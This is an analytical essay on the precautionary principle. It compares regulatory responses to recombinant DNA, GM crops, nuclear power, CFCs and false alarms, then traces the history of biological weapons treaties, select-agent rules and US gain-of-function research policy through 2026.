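After scientists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA at a 1973 conference, two of its chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed a recombinant DNA experiment of his own. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking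 scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria either new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

Everyone observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, with lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger.

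In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories like those used for the deadliest germs. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They banned a few experiments. The guidelines bound scientists at institutions that took NIH money, but not private companies.

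That summer, Harvard's plan for a new gene-splicing laboratory alarmed some of its own scientists and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. After crowded public hearings, the city council called for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments, which it later extended, and appointed a board of local residents. The board listened to scientists on both sides and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance to this effect in February. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance also covered companies. It does not seem to have deterred them, since the biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory in the city a few years later.

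Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA nationally. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new federal commission to oversee the work. Many biologists, including some who had called for caution in 1974, lobbied against the bills, and none became law.

By then the evidence of danger was weakening. NIH scientists tested the original fear by splicing DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most routine experiments needed little more than ordinary care.

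The precautions hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to produce insulin from a human gene took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the work required maximum containment. Genentech, a new Californian company, made its insulin gene chemically, and succeeded first. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes. Diabetic patients probably lost little from the Harvard group's difficulties, because Genentech was already doing the same work by another method.

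According to Distillations, Berg told a television interviewer in March 1977 that the moratorium had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. The decision was reasonable even though the specific fear proved wrong. A few months' delay did little harm, nobody could rule out a new infectious cancer, and the scientists used the time to work out how to investigate the risk safely. It also helped that the industry barely existed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, but Genentech was not founded until 1976.

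### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Objections to releasing engineered organisms outdoors go back at least to 1983, when American activists went to court to stop a field trial of modified bacteria. The European Community required official consent for such releases from 1990, before any genetically modified (GM) crop was on sale there. The dispute in Europe began when people stopped trusting the officials who applied this rule.

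In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. American GM soya arrived in Europe later that year, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, fearing allergies and other harm to health, damage to wildlife, and the power of companies such as Monsanto over farmers. Supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, says in *WTO Ruling Against EU Unlikely to Increase GM Acceptance* that the European Union (EU) stopped granting GM approvals in 1998 in response to this pressure.

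Europe's freeze on GM approvals was never written into law. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, which the European side had denied, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006). Five member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had held up approvals through various acts and omissions. The panel condemned the delay but did not decide whether GM food was safe.

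USTR, the American trade office that brought the complaint, counted more than 25 products stuck in the approval process. The EU then wrote stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients through the supply chain. In May 2004 it approved a GM sweetcorn made by Syngenta, according to GMWatch's *Monsanto scientist helped author GM guide*.

American industry groups said the freeze had cost exporters about $300 million a year since 1998, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. That figure comes from the companies that lost the sales. The loss to the world was probably smaller, because other farmers would have made some of those sales. The campaign also affected Zambia, which refused American GM maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared losing European customers for its own crops.

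Critics of precaution usually cite a much larger harm, from the delay of Golden Rice. Scientists engineered this rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that the delay in India had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade.

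Wesseler and Zilberman's method assumes that delaying a crop's approval can be rational, because approval may be hard to reverse and the government may learn something useful by waiting. Given how large the health benefits were, they calculated that the government's perceived costs of approval must have been at least $199 million a year to justify the delay. They treated this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, though perceived costs could also include officials' sincere doubts.

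The estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from 2002. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman replied to critics that they had based this assumption on expectations at the time. But expectations about new crops are often too optimistic. The original rice contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not announce a version with about 20 times as much until 2005. If the losses were spread evenly over time, each year of technical delay would reduce the loss that opponents might have caused by about 140,000 life years.

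Glenn Stone, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, challenged the habit of blaming activists for Golden Rice's delay, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. They thought the rice was still years from farmers' fields. The Genetic Literacy Project, which supports GM crops, objected that Stone and Glover had never concluded that activists were blameless. The rice could have been years away and activists still partly responsible. The Philippines approved it for planting in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers and activists brought a case. By then, opposition was clearly causing some of the delay.

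The fears about eating GM food have not been borne out. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Some environmental problems have appeared, such as weeds that resist the herbicides farmers use on GM crops, but these are familiar in farming and fall far short of ruin.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan's other reactors shut for routine inspections over the following year. Only two restarted before August 2015, and they ran for about a year. Restarts from August 2015 were under stricter safety standards issued in 2013.

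Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, looked for deaths caused by the shutdown. Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels and raised prices, with larger increases in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to estimate how much higher prices reduced electricity use, and how much that increased deaths in very cold weather, since people who cannot afford to heat their homes are more likely to die of heart and lung disease.

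Neidell and colleagues concluded that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the Fukushima nuclear accident. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, they put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They expected deaths from higher prices to exceed this total within four years if their estimates held for the whole country. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports more deaths in very cold weather but no longer compares them with the accident's toll.

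The winter deaths should be weighed against the benefit of the shutdown, which was a lower chance of another accident. Comparing them with the deaths from Fukushima is the wrong way to judge the shutdown, because keeping other reactors closed could not prevent deaths that had already happened. The government could also have kept the reactors closed and helped poor households with their heating bills. Still, the study identifies a real harm that few people would have noticed, because death certificates don't list high electricity prices as a cause of death.

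The evacuation figure may matter more, because the evacuation was a precaution and it caused most of the accident's deaths, about nine for every projected radiation death. It also prevented some deaths, since some people would have received more radiation if they had stayed. But many of those who died in the evacuation were frail patients whom rescuers moved in a hurry, and a slower evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes would probably have saved lives.

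Germany had decided to give up nuclear power years before the 2011 Fukushima accident, but in 2010 it extended its reactors' lives. Within days of the accident, it closed eight of its 17 reactors, and that summer parliament set a timetable for closing the rest. The last three shut in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine learning model on hourly power plant records to predict how much each plant would produce, then compared production with and without the closed reactors. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues estimated the extra air pollution and resulting deaths, and put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of this came from additional deaths, about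 1,100 a year according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. That implies a value of roughly $7.6 million for each death.

In the journal version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

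A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €1 trillion. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent a yearly risk of 0.3% to 0.8%. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for more than 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents at the highest severity level, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.14% chance of such an accident each year. The closures therefore look like a mistake unless an accident would cost well over €2 trillion or German reactors were more dangerous than average.

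Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, however, and a model of how existing plants run hour by hour does not show what Germany would have built over 20 years. Closing the reactors may have strengthened political support for wind and solar power. It can also be hard to tell how much of a decline in reactor building was due to precaution. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American electricity companies were already cancelling and postponing reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 projects, mainly because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

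### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the working fluid in refrigerators and the propellant in spray cans. They were popular because they were cheap, did not burn and did not poison anyone. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light:

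Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer and crop damage. Because CFCs last for decades, the loss would continue long after people stopped using them.

When Molina and Rowland published their theory that CFCs destroy ozone, nobody had measured any loss of it. Manufacturers said governments should wait for proof. But shoppers began to avoid aerosols, and Oregon passed a law against CFC spray cans in 1975. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Aerosols were an easy place to begin because a pump or a different gas could replace the propellant. World production of CFCs fell for a few years and then rose again as industry found other uses for them,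 including cleaning electronics.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen drastically each spring. The "ozone hole" was much worse than any model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were responsible. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries more time.

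The Montreal Protocol also allowed its limits to be changed. Panels of experts had to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. If governments could not agree on stricter limits for a listed chemical, a two-thirds majority that included enough of the main users could adopt them. The new limits then bound every member without another round of ratification. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline to 1996.

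CFCs were easier to control than pathogens or software for several reasons. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce those as well. But the warning that CFCs would damage the ozone layer was right, and scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

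CFCs are the best case for acting before there is proof of harm. The first American ban came seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and the CFCs already in the air by then would have kept destroying ozone whatever governments did.

### Late lessons and false alarms

Four cases cannot show how often precaution is right, and each side of the argument has its own favourite examples. The best-known collection on the side of precaution is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). It contains 14 case studies, according to *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, an article in the environmental trade publication edie. In all of them, including asbestos and CFCs, governments acted late or not at all despite early warnings. The editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary,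 but received none they thought suitable.

A collection of ignored warnings that came true shows that ignoring warnings can be disastrous, but not how often it is, because the collection leaves out warnings that governments ignored without any harm. Critics of precaution do the opposite and collect scares they think were baseless.

Hansen and Tickner's review, published in the agency's second volume in 2013, examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. It counted a case as a "false positive" only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

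| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Governments took no action | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Seven of the alleged false alarms came from Aaron Wildavsky, who favoured learning by trial and error. Hansen and Tickner judged five of those seven to be real risks, including acid rain and global warming. Critics had also listed ozone depletion as a false alarm.

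The four confirmed false alarms were all American. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. From 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that apparently does not operate in people. It was also slow to allow radiation for killing germs in food.

The fourth was swine flu. In early 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine. No epidemic came, but the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but officials thought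 distributing it would then take too long. With hindsight, storing it would have been the better precaution, because the vaccinations could not be undone when no epidemic came.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and his colleagues found so few false alarms because they were too ready to call a risk real. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and doubtful statistical associations as proven causes. This criticism has some merit, as does the simpler one that the 32 unsettled cases, which include GM crops, could still prove to be false alarms. If they all did, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to 41% (36 of 88 cases). The list also omits recombinant DNA, arguably the most famous false alarm.

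Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but the 88 cases they examined do not support this because they are not a representative sample of precautions. The cases do show that critics' examples are unreliable, since at least 11 involved no regulation. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, but the saccharin warning lasted until 2000, and American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for well over a decade.

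Even a careful list of past cases is likely to miss more false alarms than ignored warnings, because ignored warnings leave victims and lawsuits, while an unnecessary ban may leave nothing for a researcher to find.

### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

People often treat Europe as an experiment in precaution and the United States as the comparison. In *The politics of precaution* (2012), the American political scientist David Vogel argued that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules were generally stricter after that. The regulation of GM crops fits his account well.

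Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied that Vogel had generalised from prominent cases. For their book *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), they had listed 2,878 risks mentioned in American and European publications, drawn 100 at random, and compared how early and how strictly the United States and Europe regulated them between 1970 and 2004. In about a third of the sample, the two were equally cautious throughout. In another fifth, one side was always stricter, Europe about as often as the United States. Only five of the 100 risks showed the reversal that Vogel described.

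Their case studies were similarly mixed. Europe became more cautious about GM food, toxic chemicals and climate change. The United States became more cautious about tobacco, fine particles in the air, terrorism and the danger of catching mad cow disease from donated blood.

Vogel replied that he was interested only in important risks caused by businesses. Wiener and colleagues found that businesses caused at least 80 of the 100 risks in their sample, and that the five reversals made up only 6% of these. They added that tobacco and fine particles probably kill more people than any other risk in either book.

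Random selection makes their account more convincing than Vogel's as a description of regulation in general. But they scored the rules as written, not how well officials enforced them, and their data end in 2004. They also compared the two sides only with each other, so both might have been too cautious or not cautious enough. Critics of precaution therefore cannot treat GM crops as typical of European regulation, and its defenders cannot assume that a country practises precaution just because it praises it.

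### Which rules changed with the evidence

The times in the table start from the warning that led to each rule. For example, people had worried about nuclear accidents long before Fukushima, but the reactor closures were a response to that accident.

| Case | First warning | First binding rule | Years between | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1973 | 1976, NIH funding conditions | 3 | The feared diseases did not appear |
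| GM crops, Europe | 1983 | 1990, consent for releases | 7 | No added danger found in eating approved crops |
| Reactor shutdowns, Japan | 2011 | 2013, new safety standards | 2 | Higher prices probably caused winter deaths |
| Reactor closures, Germany | 2011 | 2011, closure timetable | Less than 1 | Costs probably exceeded benefits |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, US aerosol ban; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4; 13 | The warning was right |

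Early binding rules are clearly possible. Each of these cases produced one within seven years, though a global agreement on CFCs took 13. Acting quickly did not guarantee a good decision, since Germany was the fastest and probably made the worst one.

The NIH guidelines and the Montreal Protocol changed most as knowledge grew. NIH relaxed its guidelines when the danger proved small, while governments tightened the Protocol when the danger proved large. Both had experts assigned to keep reviewing the evidence, and both let officials change technical limits without returning to a legislature. If Congress had passed one of the recombinant DNA bills in 1977, it might have locked that year's fears into law. That supports Gary Marchant's case for softer rules. But the Montreal Protocol is legally binding, and governments tightened it twice within about five years of signing it, so a binding rule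 can adapt if its drafters plan for this.

Nobody had formally adopted the European freeze on GM crops, so it had no expiry date and no test that a crop could pass to end it. The EU ended it by passing labelling rules, which addressed consumers' distrust but not whether the crops were dangerous. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy. This was probably more honest, because much of the opposition had never been about safety.

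Powerful groups also have to want the revision, or at least not resist it. Biologists wanted looser guidelines, and DuPont could profit from a worldwide switch to its new products. European shoppers had little reason to want GM food, since the early crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies. The children who might have benefited from Golden Rice had no influence over the decision.

Some precautions are much easier to reverse than others. Japan kept most of its reactors in working order and could restart them once it had new standards, whereas Germany dismantled its own, so a later government that wanted nuclear power would have to build new ones. Scientists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 could resume them the following year, and their experiments under containment produced the evidence that let NIH relax the rules.

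## Controls on biological weapons, pathogens and risky research

Governments have mostly added controls on biological weapons and dangerous pathogens, one at a time, over half a century, whereas NIH loosened its gene-splicing guidelines as the fear that prompted them faded. A treaty binds governments, and export rules cover companies that sell equipment. In the United States, laboratories that hold listed germs must register by law, and scientists who take federal money must meet funding conditions.

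### The renunciation of 1969 and the treaty of 1972

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon gave up the biological weapons that the American military had been making since the Second World War. He ordered the destruction of the stockpile, limited research to defence, and added toxins to the ban three months later. His advisers thought the weapons slow, dependent on the weather and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. Biological weapons were also cheap, so the United States had no interest in showing poorer countries how useful they might be.

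Public concern had some influence. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and members of Congress began asking about chemical and biological weapons together. But Nixon kept the chemical stockpile, which had caused the alarm and which the military valued more than biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose and not on a list of organisms, it has never needed an amendment to cover new techniques. A weapon made from an engineered virus would violate it, as an anthrax bomb would. But purpose is hard for outsiders to check. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon,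 and a small stock of a deadly germ is legal if scientists use it to test a treatment.

The Biological Weapons Convention binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an inquiry.

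The treaty also leaves it to each government to extend the ban to its own citizens. Congress did not do so until 1990, when it made developing a biological weapon a crime that can carry a life sentence.

### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

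Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch a determined violator and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

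The objection about cheats was partly right, since a weapons maker could clean out a fermenter before inspectors arrived. But Biopreparat, a network of large institutes with thousands of staff, would have been much harder to hide from regular inspectors than a single room. The objection about secrets came from a well-organised industry, which is the kind of opponent we would expect from the argument about public pressure.

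Two months later, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The attack did not revive the protocol, and in December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiations.

Talks resumed in a weaker form. A working group is due to send recommendations on seven subjects, including verification, to a review conference in 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates made progress in August 2026 on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on the transfer of materials and technology. They had five negotiating days left to finish their report. Even if they agree on everything, the review body would help members understand new dangers but would not give anyone the power to inspect a laboratory.

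### Export lists and Resolution 1540

The Australia Group tries to keep weapons programmes from buying what they need. Fifteen countries and the European Commission formed it in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, made partly with materials from Western companies. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. Members keep common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, such as large fermenters, and require exporters to get a licence for anything listed. They have also agreed that if one member refuses a sale, the others will consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

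The arrangement is non-binding between governments, but each member enforces the lists through its own export law. China and Russia are not members. Export rules also do not stop someone from buying listed items inside a member country. Cathell (2026), in *US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk*, reported that US federal agencies had been selling used laboratory equipment of types flagged as high-risk exports.

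Resolution 1540 was meant to cover countries outside such groups. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, after the September 2001 attacks and the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold nuclear technology to several governments. It requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and to secure related materials. These requirements are binding, but the committee that oversees them can only ask for reports and offer help, so a poor country with few biologists and many other problems has little reason to comply quickly.

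### The Select Agent Program

The strictest American controls apply to select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list. They began with a mail-order purchase in May 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, bought three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for how he ordered them. In March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had also tried to make anthrax and botulinum toxin, had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

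In 1996 Congress passed a law on shipping dangerous agents, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to tell anyone. When the anthrax letters arrived in 2001, the government had no complete list of places that held the bacteria. Congress extended the law to possession in 2002. The health department's rule that December cited the anthrax attacks as an example of the misuse it was meant to prevent (Federal Register, 2002).

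A university, company or government laboratory must register before it can possess, use or transfer a listed agent. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024, of which 36% were academic and 17% commercial. It approved seven new organisations that year, from three new applications and twelve left over from earlier years.

Each person who will handle the agents then needs clearance. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searches its records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person", such as a serious criminal conviction. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a listed agent can go to prison under federal law (*18 USC 175b*). At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. The government denied 18 applicants that year, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

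A records check cannot detect what someone has not yet done. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access. In 2010 President Obama created a top tier for the biological agents at greatest risk of misuse, and people who work with them are now also continually assessed for behaviour and reliability. In his order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, Obama also acknowledged concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

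Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024. Laboratories must get approval before they transfer or import an agent, and the programme approved 231 such requests. Laboratories must also immediately report any theft, loss or release. A release includes a worker's exposure to an agent as well as an agent's escape beyond primary barriers such as safety cabinets.

| Reports in 2024 | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
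| Theft | 0 | |
| Loss | 9 | One recovered; eight were errors in record keeping |
| Release | 273 | No illness, death or spread outside a laboratory |

The Federal Select Agent Program also reports no deaths among workers in regulated laboratories since 2003, and no illness in the general public from their work. This is a good record, but it depends on laboratories noticing their mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah, at the site of the 1968 nerve gas trial, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it was dead.

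CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* lists fines per violation of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and up to five years in prison for criminal violations. The programme can also suspend or revoke a registration. It did neither in 2024, though it referred one organisation to investigators and passed 14 matters to the FBI. An encyclopedia entry, Azizi Search's *Select Agent Program*, summarises testimony that the health department's inspector general had found violations in 30 of 68 cases referred since the 2002 law, and that no federal agency had been fined. Government laboratories therefore seem to face less risk of penalties than private ones.

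The list can lag behind new threats. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, but the government did not add the SARS virus to it until 2012. An engineered virus that nobody has seen before may not be on the list.

### Gain-of-function research from 2011 to 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the contested kind can produce a pathogen that isn't on any control list. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. The groups hoped to learn which mutations would signal a coming pandemic. Critics feared that the viruses might escape, or that others would use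 the papers as instructions.

A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he published. NIH had funded much of the work but had no formal procedure for identifying such experiments before approving the money.

Flu researchers voluntarily stopped the experiments for a year. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to check their projects on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment. More rules followed in February 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Universities received similar duties in 2014.

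In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. No one fell ill, but the incidents led the White House to pause federal funding that October for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing proposed experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus.

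The framework applied only to projects that funding officials chose to refer, and they referred very few. NIH did not refer experiments on bat coronaviruses that it had helped fund in Wuhan, because its staff judged that the work fell outside the definition. After COVID-19 appeared in the same city, that decision became a national controversy. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

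In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

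That policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but it never took effect. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials took almost 15 months to do so.

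In the meantime, NIH had to decide what counted as dangerous without a finished definition. In July 2025 it suspended funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026. In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bars federal funding for any experiment that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species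 it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

Research with only the potential to produce such an outcome can still get funding, but a single federal board of officials and experts must first review it and recommend that it go ahead, normally within 90 days. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions "of concern", and agencies must assess the risk of other sensitive work abroad.

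Scientists themselves do most of the detection. Before applying for money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and the university must certify the answer. If results are more dangerous than expected, the researcher must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The board may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is safe, according to the U.S. government's text.

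Suppose a laboratory would lose $1 million a year in grants for five years if it were caught making a false statement. If the board audited a quarter of the statements and caught every false one among them, the expected loss from making a false statement would be $1.25 million. If the board audited none, the laboratory would be at risk only if a colleague reported the false statement. The policy increases that risk by tying compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and share the money recovered.

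Scientists disagreed about the resulting policy. Simon Wain-Hobson approved of it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) because he read it as prohibiting experiments like the ferret studies, and because it accounts for risks that no list could anticipate. Other experts said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Lipsitch said that officials could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

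His worry follows from the definitions. Virologists often adapt a human virus to mice so that they can test drugs on it, which changes the species it infects. Whether this work counts as dangerous depends on how much harm someone expects if the virus escapes. The earlier policies relied more on lists, which missed anything new but were easier to apply. Under the broader definition, cautious universities may drop useful work rather than risk losing funding for five years.

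The timetable is also unclear, because one passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that work NIH paused in 2025 stays suspended until the guidance and the review board are in place.

### Early, broad and up to date?

Most of these controls followed an event that frightened people, though the event was often small or happened elsewhere.

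| Control | Event shortly before it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Member governments |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Iraq's chemical attacks | Exporters in member countries |
| Rules on shipping select agents, 1996 | Tokyo attack and plague order, 1995 | American laboratories that ship or receive them |
| Rules on possessing select agents, 2002 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Everyone in the United States |
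| Resolution 1540, 2004 | September 2001 attacks; Khan network | All governments |
| First gain-of-function rules, 2012 | Bird flu experiments, 2011 | Federal funding agencies |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Federally funded scientists |
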